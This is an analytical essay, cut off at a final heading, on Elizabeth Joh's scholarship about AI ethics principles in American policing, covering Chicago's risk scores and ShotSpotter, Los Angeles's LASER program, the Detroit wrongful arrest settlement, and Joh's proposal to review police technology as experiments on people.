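# Elizabeth Joh on AI ethics principles and the governance of American policing

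## What the 2022 essay argues

In *Ethical AI in American Policing* (2022), published in the Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies, Elizabeth E. Joh argues that AI ethics principles can do little for police departments until someone adapts them to police work, and to American police work in particular. Joh is a law professor at the University of California, Davis, and has written about policing and technology since the mid-2000s. Her UC Davis School of Law profile, *Elizabeth E. Joh*, lists articles on DNA databases, police robots, body cameras and predictive software. In 2020 and 2021 she also sat on a working group that wrote AI principles for the University of California.

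AI ethics principles are published statements of values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that AI systems should respect. One example is the University of California's set. As Yadira Galindo explains in *UC Adopts Recommendations for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the university's working group had to settle on principles for buying, developing, using and monitoring AI, and it then looked at four high-risk areas: health, human resources, policing and student experience. The principles drew on what UC Tech News, in *UC Develops Principles to Guide Use of AI*, calls a "growing consensus". They take up about a page of the University of California's final report (2021), while the chapter on health alone takes up twelve.

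### The tools and the departments

American police use AI for many jobs. Licence plate readers identify passing cars, face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces, and risk scoring programs rank people or places by how likely they are to be involved in crime. Joh (2022) explains in *Reckless Automation in Policing*, a second article from the same year, that these tools appeal to police because they can sift information at a scale and speed no human officer could match. Some officers now also use software that drafts their reports from body-camera audio, and California has become the second state to require a notice when they do, as the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson reports in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*.

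Generalizing about how "the American police" should use these tools is hard because there is no single American police force. The country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Some are federal or state bodies, but most are local and answer to a city council, a mayor or a county. Joh wrote in *Policing, Race, & Technology* (2021) that a president has only "limited powers of intervention" over them. "There is no Home Office in the United States," she told the British House of Lords' Justice and Home Affairs Committee that September, according to the transcript, *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). The Home Office is the British ministry responsible for policing.

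Police departments adopt and drop technology case by case. Joh told the committee about a small Californian city that was among the first to adopt predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen, and later became the first American city to ban it. Los Angeles pulled back from some of its predictive programs after outside audits. Neither decision bound other departments. Joh called the result "the wild west", apologising for the analogy.

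### The argument

The essay follows up on Joh's 2018 article in the Seattle University Law Review, "Artificial Intelligence and Policing: First Questions". There she observed that police departments were already using AI to pick out suspicious people and places, and asked what questions the public should raise about it. In the 2022 essay, she treats those questions as familiar. She writes that people know AI in policing causes problems, but "we don't quite know what to do about them".

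Joh argues that there are already plenty of principles for responsible AI, and a consensus is emerging on which values belong in them, but the United States still lacks a shared framework for AI in policing. Repeating the general principles is therefore of limited value to police. More useful principles would take into account the specific context of policing, particularly the American experience of it.

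Joh's modest thesis is that a principle fitted to police work in the United States will help a department more than one written for everybody. She accepts the consensus values and doesn't suggest that police need a separate morality. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, starts its *Police AI Policy Guidance* from a similar observation, that agencies and policymakers lack practical guidance on what a strong AI policy should include.

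Guidance can meet one of Joh's two conditions without meeting the other. West Midlands Police in England set up an ethics committee on new technologies, which another witness at the Lords hearing, the surveillance scholar Rosamunde Van Brakel, recommended as a model worth watching. The committee is highly specific to policing, but it was not designed for American policing. A federal statement on AI in all public services would apply to the United States but would not be specific to policing.

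### Why policing needs guidance of its own

In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, Joh points out that the stakes are higher in automated policing than in song recommendation, because its errors lead to street stops, traffic stops or arrests.

But Joh's own evidence to the Lords shows the limits of the argument from high stakes. One member asked her how to tell acceptable risk assessment, such as insurers do, from the unacceptable kind in policing. She replied that for some communities she saw no difference. People have lost control of their data, she said, and it follows them when they apply for a loan, look for a job or encounter the police. Policing was "just one instance of a society-wide problem". She added that risk assessment is especially troubling where liberty is at issue. Still, if banks and employers can also upend a life, serious consequences alone don't show that police need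 separate principles.

A better reason is where police data comes from and what officers do with the output. Chicago is one of the two main cases in *Reckless Automation in Policing*. In 2012 the city's police began using risk models, known as the "heat list", to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot within the next eighteen months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated a score for everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including most black men in the city aged 20 to 29. Everyone in the department could look up the scores, and officers visited the homes of people who ranked high. The department dropped the program in November 2019. The city's independent inspector general reported in 2020 that the scores were unreliable and may have led to harsher charges against people whose earlier arrests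 had not resulted in convictions.

A general principle requiring the department to use accurate data would have left much of this problem unaddressed. An arrest record can be accurate, but the arrest itself is a police decision, and the model treated that decision as a reason for more police attention. A principle written for police would have to specify whether an arrest without a conviction may count against a person at all, a question that people drafting principles for hospitals or banks have no reason to consider.

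### "Solutions for fixing machines"

Besides ethics principles, there are proposals for algorithmic accountability, which address bias, secrecy and error in automated decisions by fixing the technology or opening it to scrutiny. Joh summarises the main proposals in *Reckless Automation in Policing*.

One group of proposals concerns training data, the examples from which a system learns. Software trained on many more white faces than others will make more mistakes on everyone else, so reformers want better data, or a ban or pause until the problem is solved. Joh cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested whether commercial software could classify a face as male or female. The software was almost always right about white men but was wrong about black women up to a third of the time. Matching a face to a name is a different task, and a 2019 federal study that Joh also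 cites is more relevant to police work. It found markedly more false identifications of African-American and Asian faces than of white ones.

Bias can also come from a program's design. A hiring program that uses men as its model of a good employee will rate women lower even if its data is complete. Some scholars therefore argue that the public should have access to both the source code and the data sets.

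Even the programmers of some complex systems cannot explain why the system produced a particular result, which is known as the "black box" problem. This has led to calls for a right to an explanation when someone loses a job or a benefit because of a machine's decision. Joh notes that there is no wide agreement on what form the explanation should take.

The last problem is access to information held by vendors. Police departments mostly buy or license their tools from private companies, which can refuse to disclose how the tools work by claiming that this is a trade secret. Companies have refused criminal defendants who asked for the source code of software that linked them to a crime by analysing difficult DNA samples.

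Joh thinks these proposals matter, but she objects that they all assume a technological process is what needs fixing. "These are solutions for fixing machines," she writes, and people continue to live with the mistakes until the fixes arrive.

In her other main case, police arrested the wrong man after a face recognition search. In 2018 someone stole $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in Detroit. An examiner for the Michigan state police ran a still from the security video through a system with access to 49 million photographs. The software returned possible matches, which officers are supposed to treat as leads. Instead, detectives put a picture of one of the matches, Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, into a photo line-up, and a store employee picked him out. Police arrested him at home in front of his wife and daughter and held him overnight. Better training data might have kept his picture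 off the list. But as Joh told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee, there was "really no human follow up", and no change to the software would have supplied any. A more accurate system might make officers less likely to follow up, if they came to trust it more.

The complaint is a little too sweeping. Joh credits the accountability movement with local laws that make police give notice of new surveillance technology and report on its use. Those laws regulate departments, and a ban on face recognition doesn't fix a machine either. She was more precise when she told the House of Lords that algorithmic accountability began with bias, fairness and transparency and had moved on to whether police should use some tools at all. Her criticism best fits the proposals about data and code. Her alternative starts with the people on whom police use the tools, and in *Police Technology Experiments*, Joh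 (2025) develops it into a case for treating such tools as experiments on human subjects.

### Why the guidance has to be American

Joh's second condition mainly concerns race and trust. She told the Lords that many American communities have little trust in government, and that places with a history of overpolicing extend their distrust of the police to new technology. In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, she argues that police also tend to deploy new tools in those places, and that the people most affected are black, brown and poor, and have little political power. They will hear an assurance of fairness differently from people in a town that has always got on with its police. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* independently supports her point, warning that the relationship between policing and race in the United States makes it hard to apply lessons from other countries.

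Other countries have their own particular circumstances too. Colin Gavaghan, who chaired an expert panel on new technology for the New Zealand police, gave evidence alongside Joh and argued on similar grounds for rules that fit each country. New Zealand's government has treaty obligations to the Māori, and face recognition had performed poorly on Māori and Pacific Island faces in a trial there. The condition therefore looks like a local case of a general rule that guidance should reflect the history between a police force and the people it polices.

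The decentralized structure of American policing also shapes how departments acquire their tools. Joh's example for the Lords was the largest maker of police body cameras, which offered every American department a year of free cameras. Departments that accepted had to use the company's software and keep their video on its servers. By the end of the year, they had so much footage there that many presumably felt they had to stay. A local department on a tight budget will find that kind of offer hard to refuse, and its city may never debate it.

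### What "be transparent" leaves open

A general principle can leave much undecided. To take an example that is not Joh's, suppose an American city has adopted a one-line rule that its use of AI must be transparent, and its police department wants a face recognition system.

The rule doesn't specify whether the department must tell the city council, the public, or each defendant the software helped identify. These are very different duties, since a notice on the city's website is no use to a defendant who doesn't know that software helped identify him. Joh told the Lords that defendants often cannot find out which technologies police used in their case.

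Transparency also leaves open when police must disclose a tool. A department that announces a system a year after signing the contract has been transparent, in a sense. Joh wants new tools vetted in public beforehand, and by then the police should be able to explain how a tool works and where it goes wrong. Even a rule requiring notice "before purchase" would not cover a free trial, because the department hasn't bought anything.

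The rule also specifies no consequence for a department that tells nobody. A judge might exclude the evidence, the council might cancel the contract, or nothing might happen. Two departments could do opposite things on every one of these points and both sincerely report that they follow the principle.

Joh would like legislatures above the city level to supply the specifics. Her 2021 article in *Science* recommended state and national legislation, according to UC Davis' *Facial Recognition, Cameras, Other Tools Police Use Raise Questions About Accountability*. She told the Lords that national rules would be ideal, and that the dozens of American cities then writing their own were not a good example for another country to follow. This is slightly at odds with the essay, because a national rule has to work for both New York's police and a department with five officers, and the more departments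 a rule must cover, the more it resembles the broad principles she finds unhelpful.

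## Why principles do not bind the police

A principle can meet both conditions in Joh's 2022 essay and still leave a department free to ignore it. The Policing Project's *Principles for Sound Governance of High-Risk AI in Public Safety* address law enforcement specifically. Under one of them, agencies "should" disclose any role an AI system played in prosecuting someone, which is fairly precise but only a recommendation. If a detective hides a face recognition search from a defendant, the defendant can't go to a judge based on these principles alone.

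An enforceable rule must specify who has to obey it, who can complain about a breach, and what happens then. "An officer who uses face recognition must tell the defence before trial, or the judge may exclude the evidence" specifies all three. Many real laws fall between principles and enforceable rules because they put a clear duty on the police but don't specify what follows a breach.

### What the Fourth Amendment leaves out

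Joh (2025) gives four causes for the spread of algorithmic surveillance tools in *Police Technology Experiments*. These tools are software that sorts large amounts of data, or draws inferences from it, to direct police attention. One cause is that they fit poorly with the Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

The Fourth Amendment binds the police, and a defendant can ask a judge to throw out evidence that officers got by violating it. But its limits on searches apply only if the police have "searched" something in the legal sense. Looking at what a person shows to the public generally doesn't count, and neither, traditionally, does collecting records that the person has handed to a company. Police can therefore gather a great deal of data on faces and transactions, which are Joh's examples, without a warrant or any particular suspicion.

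The Supreme Court narrowed this gap in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone company records that show where a customer's phone has been. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), the Court held that obtaining as little as seven days of these records was a search, even though the company held them, because people take their phones everywhere and the records reveal so much about them. Root (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, quotes the Court as saying that nobody loses all protection "by venturing into the public sphere". Read broadly, that could call a lot of police surveillance into question. The decision itself covered phone location records, though, and Joh wrote in January 2025 that it was still unclear how far it applied to other digital data.

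The Court has since gone further. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google hand over data about every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Officers narrowed the list in stages until Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie. In June 2026 the Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that acquiring his location data was a search. The vote was 6–3, according to Macdonald's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (2026). The case concerned a few hours of data, rather than the days or months at issue in *Carpenter*, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

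This extends a binding rule, but it concerns phone location. Neither case was about a face on a shop's security video or arrest records in the police's own files, which Chicago's risk scores were based on.

Chatrie's case also shows that police can break a binding rule and still benefit. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence under an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith.

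### Money and salesmen

Police departments had their own reasons to want the tools. Community policing, which relied more on local input and problem-solving than on law enforcement, was popular in the 1980s, but Joh recounts that people came to doubt whether it reduced crime. Then the 2008 recession cut police budgets. Technology companies offered more surveillance for less money, and a Los Angeles chief of detectives recommended predictive policing to prevent crime and make the most of scarce staff. The president of one vendor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, boasted that his system cost less than a police helicopter and covered 10,000 times the area.

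The federal government has little power to command local police, but it has paid for a good deal of their technology. Local police receive funds from Congress, a share of the property they seize in connection with federal crimes, and sometimes equipment. Joh notes in *Reckless Automation in Policing* that Chicago had $3.8 million in federal funding for its risk scores. The federal government could attach conditions to such funding, and departments would have to accept them to get the money.

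Vendors are the third cause on Joh's list. Most departments can't build their own software, so they buy data analysis from Palantir or cameras and video storage from Axon. Besides offering free trials, companies help departments apply for funding and get through public bidding. Joh objects that these firms end up making some of the most important decisions about how a tool works and who controls it. A statement of principles for police departments doesn't cover those decisions.

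The Policing Project wants police departments to write safety and reliability into their contracts with vendors, with penalties if the system fails. Such a contract would bind the vendor, but enforcing it would be up to the department, which may not want to embarrass its supplier. Someone the software wrongly picks out is not a party to the contract.

### The rules there are

The remaining cause Joh identifies is the lack of significant regulation. When she wrote in January 2025, no comprehensive federal regulation governed how police use these tools. There is more law now, but most of it is local or narrow.

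Surveillance ordinances are local laws that require police to disclose surveillance technology or get approval for it. Joh's two articles cite a 2020 study that found 14 and a 2021 study that found 16. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which promotes such laws as "Community Control Over Police Surveillance", now counts 26, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin. The ACLU of Georgia says they cover nearly 18 million people, which is about one American in twenty. Counts depend on what they include. The privacy group S.T.O.P. found 15 such ordinances in February 2020, but in *New CCOPS On The Beat* it also reports that at least 25 localities had some kind of limit or oversight by January 2021.

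Most of these ordinances require police to write an impact report and a use policy for each new technology, as the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers explains in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*. Almost all require an elected body, usually the city council, to approve the purchase, and many also require annual reports. The approval requirement is a big improvement on a principle because it lets someone outside the police block a purchase before the money is spent. But only "several" of the ordinances have an enforcement mechanism. Without one, a department that skips the vote may face nothing worse than angry council members.

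More than a dozen states regulate face recognition, drones or licence plate readers, Kiowa County Press reports in *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. The two newest state laws cover software that drafts police reports, and California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, is the more detailed. Its sponsor worried about AI "hallucinations", false statements that the software makes up, because a police report can help decide whether someone goes to jail, according to the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*.

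The law is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. Every department must have a policy requiring each AI-drafted report to name the program and carry a prominent notice that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. Vendors may not sell or share the data, though they may use it to improve their systems.

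These duties are specific enough for anyone to check whether a department has met them, but the section contains no penalty and no right to sue. Its definition of artificial intelligence starts out broad, but then limits the section to programs that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The section therefore does not help a Californian whom face recognition wrongly identifies. The duty to keep first drafts may prove the most useful provision, because a defence lawyer who obtains one can see what the officer changed or failed to change.

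Utah's SB 180, which took effect in May 2025, covers generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to have a policy listing the permitted tools and tasks. Any report or record that AI helped write must carry a disclaimer and the author's certification that he or she has checked it. The only consequence the law mentions is a required acknowledgment in the policy that a violation "may result in administrative disciplinary action by the head of the law enforcement agency", which leaves discipline to the police chief's discretion. A 2026 bill to amend the law would have kept that clause. It passed the state senate, but LegiList's *SB 205* (2026) shows no sign that it became law.

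Other states have tried broader approaches. According to the research organisation CNA (2026), Texas requires public disclosure of AI systems, notice to people affected by automated decisions, and a way to get human review. CNA considers Colorado the most restrictive of the four states it compared, with annual impact assessments and explicit limits on predictive policing and face recognition. It also credits Utah with strict procurement rules, although SB 180 itself has none.

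The federal government has mostly left the regulation of police AI to the states. An executive order of December 2025 called for federal legislation that would override some state AI laws, but not those on a state government's own use of AI. The national policy framework of March 2026 makes the same exception and mentions law enforcement by name. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes that states remain free to regulate police AI. In states that don't, a police department may have no AI law to follow.

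The federal government's rules for its own agencies have a patchy record too. In late 2023 the White House budget office drafted guidance that would have required federal agencies to show a measurable benefit from any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they couldn't. The Policing Project (2024) urged the Justice Department to hold law enforcement to that standard, but the guidance would not have bound city police departments. Even for federal agencies, a requirement did not guarantee full disclosure. The Justice Department already had to publish an inventory of its AI uses, but the six it listed did not include face recognition at the FBI and three other agencies, although federal auditors had reported that all four used it significantly. The auditors also found in 2023 that only 5% of FBI staff with access to face recognition had completed any training in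 it.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams, the man Detroit police wrongly arrested over the stolen watches, eventually won a set of rules that a court can enforce.

The theft was in 2018 and the arrest in 2020. The state police had searched with software from a company that started out managing mugshots and later added face recognition developed by subcontractors. In *Reckless Automation in Policing*, Joh writes that the company did not measure its systems for accuracy or bias. The software included algorithms that the 2019 federal study had found less accurate on African-American and Asian faces, and Williams is black. Officers held him overnight and took his fingerprints and a DNA sample. Detectives later admitted they had the wrong man.

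Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, so it is hard to identify a rule on the technology that anyone broke. The police department told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that "general policies governing technology" had guided its officers. The case illustrates Joh's argument well. Williams's 2021 lawsuit relied on the much older rule that police need probable cause to arrest someone. He alleged that the detective misled the judge who approved the warrant by leaving important facts out of the application.

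The case ended in June 2024. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The city also agreed to change how its police work, and the new rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

Detroit police may now run face recognition only on still images, and only to investigate robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. That list excludes shoplifting, the crime Williams was accused of. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any lead. Officers can't put someone in a photo line-up based on a face recognition lead alone, as they did with Williams. To make an arrest, they need independent evidence beyond the lead and a line-up identification.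 Any violation is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. The department also had to audit its face recognition cases back to February 2017 and notify prosecutors of arrests or warrants that lacked independent support.

A court can enforce all of these terms. Any party may file a motion over a breach, and the judge can order the city to comply and, where the law allows, to pay costs and legal fees. The face recognition policy is enforceable too, because the city promised in the agreement to "implement and enforce" it. Detroit could otherwise have treated it like any other policy in the police manual. Williams's lawyer, Philip Mayor, told Michigan Public that the settlement "ensures that DPD will do what they say they will do".

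The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 28 June 2028. The city's promises to keep up the training and not to weaken the policies end the same day. After that, the Board of Police Commissioners, which approves changes to the face recognition policy, could accept a looser one.

The agreement also gives enforcement rights only to its parties, who are Williams, the city and the police chief. Another Detroiter arrested on a bad match would have to file a separate lawsuit. The agreement places no duty on the Michigan State Police, whose examiner ran the search that led to Williams, or on the company that supplied their software. Detroit officers can still ask the state police to search the state database if a supervisor approves.

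## Joh's proposal to review police technology as experiments on people

Detroit agreed to its face recognition rules four years after officers arrested Robert Williams. Joh wants police departments to consider whom a tool could hurt before they use it, an approach she models on medical research. She introduced the idea in *Reckless Automation in Policing* in 2022 and developed it into a procedure in *Police Technology Experiments* in 2025.

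Joh's 2022 article uses "reckless" in its criminal law sense of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so her claim that American policing is "rife with reckless automation" is a serious accusation. A department that buys a tool without considering whether it might hurt someone hasn't consciously disregarded a risk, and criminal lawyers would usually call that negligence. Joh doesn't establish what officials in Chicago or Detroit knew when they adopted their tools. "Reckless" fits better when a department carries on after a warning, as Chicago's did.

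In the 2025 piece, Joh shifts her emphasis to experiments, defining a police technology experiment as one in which police use an unproven automated system to surveil people and intervene on them. A department that puts a tool on the street to find out whether it works is testing it on the people who live there. She concedes in a footnote that these aren't strictly scientific experiments, because police don't use randomization to rule out other explanations for the results.

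Police sometimes use the language of research themselves. According to the 2022 article, the Los Angeles police department called the time officers spent in a predicted crime hotspot "dosage". Chicago's police department called its risk scores "experimental research" in replying to the inspector general's criticism.

The definition depends on the word "unproven", but Joh doesn't specify how much proof would be enough. Sales aren't evidence, though a vendor with customers all over the country will say that its product is proven. It is less clear whether a good trial in one city should spare the next city from running its own.

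### The Belmont principles

The Tuskegee scandal did much to shape American rules on human research. The US Public Health Service told 600 African American men that it would treat them for "bad blood", and gave them meals, medical exams and burial insurance. Its real purpose was to observe the effects of untreated syphilis, and it denied the men access to a cure. After press reports exposed the study in 1972, a national commission wrote the Belmont Report, published in 1979, which set out three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

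Joh quotes the commission's view that promising but risky research might not be justified "merely on the strength of its potential social benefits". This matters for policing because police defend most new tools by promising to reduce crime, which is a social benefit.

Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous agents, which in medical research requires informed consent. The analogy is weakest here because a policed community can't consent as a patient does. A patient can decline a trial, but someone who lives under a network of microphones can't opt out, and someone planning a shooting is unlikely to agree to a risk score. Police couldn't do their job if they needed everyone's permission. In 2022, Joh complained that departments adopt automated tools without getting "consent or input" from the community. Input is a much weaker requirement, and her 2025 procedure has no step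 for either.

Beneficence means maximizing benefits and minimizing harms, so researchers have to compare the two before they start. For a police tool, Joh suggests weighing foreseeable harms against gains such as less crime or a higher clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. The comparison is difficult because the harms and benefits often go to different people. A man whom officers stop for no good reason is harmed, while his neighbours may get a slightly safer street.

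Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The Belmont Report warned that researchers might keep turning to racial minorities and the poor because they were readily available. Joh sees the same pattern in police departments that try out tools in neighbourhoods they already police heavily.

One could reasonably reply that a tool meant to reduce shootings has to be used where shootings happen. Joh acknowledges that the Chicago neighbourhoods in question have the city's highest rates of violent crime. Residents there told federal investigators that officers treated them demeaningly, but also that police disregarded them when they were victims. Justice could therefore count in favour of using a tool that worked, but this argument is much weaker when the neighbourhoods are used to test a tool that nobody has shown to work.

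Existing research law doesn't fill the gap. Federal rules on human subjects exclude data collected for criminal investigation, as Joh notes in the 2022 article. They also define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Under that definition, the rules are less likely to cover a department that never evaluates a tool than one that runs a careful trial, which is backwards if the aim is to protect the people the tool is tried on.

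### Three stages

Joh's 2025 procedure has three stages. Before police use a tool, someone should review whether a live test is justified, whether there is another way to test the technology, and what the risks are for vulnerable communities. During the trial, the department should have a testable hypothesis, a protocol for officers to follow, a plan for collecting data, and oversight. Afterwards, someone must evaluate whether the results support the hypothesis and whether the tool caused unexpected harm. Joh writes that "no experiment deemed a failure should be permitted to continue."

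Joh's proposal would not ban the technology. She thinks some experiments are worth running, and she accepts that a tool that correctly predicted shootings could save lives. She objects that police have tried out unproven software on communities in ways they would never accept for equipment their own safety depended on. She applies the framework to three programs, two in Chicago and one in Los Angeles.

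### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, known as the "heat list", scored nearly 400,000 people partly on their arrests. The department never wrote down a hypothesis, so Joh supplies one: early police intervention with high-risk people will reduce gun violence more than other approaches. Researchers, including some from the research organisation RAND, evaluated the 2013 pilot and concluded that it "does not appear to have been successful in reducing gun violence". Under Joh's third stage, that finding should have stopped the program. Instead, the police produced four more versions of the model, which nobody evaluated, and the scoring continued until 2019.

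Joh notes in a footnote that the pilot also seemed to help police solve shootings, though the researchers couldn't establish why. If the department had started with the hypothesis that the list would help detectives solve more shootings, the pilot might have counted as a success. Whoever writes the hypothesis therefore has a lot of control over the verdict. Requiring the department to commit to a hypothesis in advance would at least prevent it from picking the most flattering result later, but it could still choose an easy test.

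The protocol was no better, since district commanders received little guidance on what to do with people on the list. Police were supposed to offer social services when they visited someone's home, but Joh reports that only 26 of the 1,024 visits they attempted in 2016 led to a meeting where anyone offered services. Even with a good evaluation, it would have been hard to tell whether the scores had failed or people had never received the help.

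Updates are a further difficulty because a trial of one version is weak evidence about the next. Chicago's list went through five versions in seven years, and vendors update modern software far more often. Joh criticises the department for not evaluating the later versions but doesn't specify how big a change should trigger a new trial.

### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system. Sensors on buildings and street lights pick up loud noises, an algorithm flags the ones that resemble gunfire, and an analyst at the company listens to the recording before police get an alert. The idea is sensible because many shootings never lead to a 911 call.

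A review before Chicago signed its biggest gunshot detection contract could have started by examining what the city's earlier systems had achieved. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago first added gunshot detection to its police cameras in 2003, and local news reported that the city later found it too expensive and ineffective. Police installed ShotSpotter in parts of four districts in 2012. In 2018 the city agreed to pay $33 million over three years for coverage of twelve districts. It based the contract on one the company already had with Louisville, Kentucky, instead of seeking competitive bids.

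Between January 2020 and May 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun offence in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The outcome is missing for about one alert in six, and excluding those alerts raises the figure to 10.9%. The inspector general could match a documented investigatory stop to only 2.1% of alerts.

This doesn't show that nine alerts in ten were false, since a shooter may leave before the police arrive and officers can miss a shell casing in the dark. The inspector general also didn't measure whether gun violence fell, which is the hypothesis Joh supplies for this experiment. The data are therefore not enough to support her conclusion that the technology "did not effectively address gun violence".

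Two studies cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General are more relevant. One found that police in St. Louis responded to 80% more reports of gunfire after the city began using ShotSpotter, with no significant reduction in crime. The other compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Joh is probably right about the hypothesis, but these studies support her view better than the 9.1% figure does.

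Joh's account of the renewal also needs correcting. In the main text of the 2025 piece, she writes that the city renewed "its three-year $33,000,000 contract" in August 2021 despite the inspector general's findings, but her footnote describes a two-year extension to August 2023. The inspector general's report confirms the two-year term and dates the extension to 22 December 2020, eight months before the report came out, so the city can't have ignored the findings when it extended the contract.

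A later renewal is a better example of her point. The inspector general's report was nearly two years old when Mayor Brandon Johnson's new administration extended the contract in 2023 for more than $10 million. The city shut the system down in September 2024, after spending more than $53 million on it. The 2020 extension suggests, though Joh doesn't say so, that the evaluation should be finished before the city decides whether to renew.

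ShotSpotter could also make people look more suspicious for living on a street with many alerts, an effect that a review beforehand might well have missed. The inspector general's staff read a sample of 72 reports of investigatory stops that mentioned the system. In ten, officers who weren't responding to a particular alert gave the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for the stop or for what they did during it. The city later agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext for stops and searches, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*.

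Joh's framework helps decide what counts as success. Suppose a gunshot detection alert sends officers to a block where they find no gun but arrest someone for drug possession. The arrest is no evidence that the technology reduces gun violence, so Joh would not count it as a success, though the department might want to.

Chicago still knows little about ShotSpotter's effects. McDevitt (2026), in *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*, recounts that a council hearing shortly after the contract expired concluded that the city would benefit from a full cost-benefit analysis. A University of Chicago project later found that homicides fell by 32.1% in the areas that had lost their sensors, and that police reached the most urgent 911 calls there 4.2 minutes faster. The project's director, Rob Vargas, said the researchers were not claiming that removing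 ShotSpotter caused either change. Homicides also fell by about 29% across the city in 2025. The vendor's chief executive objected that the study had not been peer reviewed. A trial with comparison areas chosen in advance would have provided better evidence.

The city may get another chance with the gunshot detection pilot it announced in October 2026 for six South and West Side districts. According to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026), the chief procurement officer wrote that the city would test vendors' claims independently and establish privacy safeguards "before making long-term investments", which is close to what Joh asks for. But Hecke (2026) reports in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* that the mayor's representatives didn't give details of the system when reporters asked, and that one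 alderman complained that nobody had consulted the police department.

Voters then overwhelmingly backed a referendum on bringing gunshot detection back, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. A vote is about as close as a community can get to giving consent, and this one counts against the assumption that residents would refuse. But it differs from a patient's consent, because people outside the pilot's six districts had the same vote as those inside, and because in medicine a majority of patients can't enrol one who refuses.

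On 18 November, before the pilot had begun, the city council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If she awards a contract by the deadline, Chicago will have bought its ShotSpotter replacement before the pilot has had time to produce much evidence.

### LASER in Los Angeles

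Operation LASER ran from 2011 to 2019. The name stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and its designers compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. Analysts went through arrest reports, investigative reports and the cards that officers fill in after talking to someone on the street. They picked out people with a possible link to violence or guns and gave each a score, which Joh sets out:

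- gang membership: five points
- current parole or probation: five points
- an earlier arrest with a handgun: five points
- a violent crime on the person's record: five points
- each "quality police contact" in the past two years: one point

Five contacts were therefore worth as much as being on parole. Suppose two men have ten points each, and officers stop only one of them, once a fortnight. After ten weeks he has fifteen points and the other man still has ten, though neither has done anything new. The extra points make the first man more likely to join the list of "chronic offenders". Commanders had to assign officers to follow up with people on the list through letters, home visits, and warrant or parole checks. Some program documents also suggested, wrongly, that officers could stop people just for being on the list, and those stops would add more points.

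Officers understood this. One told the sociologist Sarah Brayne, "I'm gonna give him two weeks and I'll go FI him again," meaning he would fill in another field interview card. The stop could be for something as minor as jaywalking.

The program's documents never defined a "quality" contact. The department explained informally that the underlying incident had to involve a gun, a rule that would have excluded jaywalking stops if officers had followed it. A written protocol might have prevented some of the damage, but it would not have fixed the requirement that each area keep at least twelve chronic offenders on its list at all times, with substitutes ready, even if only three people there were truly dangerous.

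A reviewer could have found the problem with the points in an afternoon by working through the formula by hand, without a live trial. This makes LASER the best of the three cases for Joh's first stage.

LASER is a harder case for Joh's last requirement, that police stop failed experiments. The Los Angeles inspector general found in 2019 that the program's goal had changed over time and that its data made it difficult to tell whether it had had any significant impact. If police must stop only the experiments that someone has "deemed a failure", a department can protect a program by collecting bad data. Elsewhere in the 2025 piece, though, Joh also condemns experiments that continue "after they fail to deliver any proof of success". Under that stricter standard, the department has to show that the tool works, and LASER should have ended years earlier. The stricter standard is the better rule,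 and a law based on her proposal would need to adopt it explicitly.

### Who would do the reviewing

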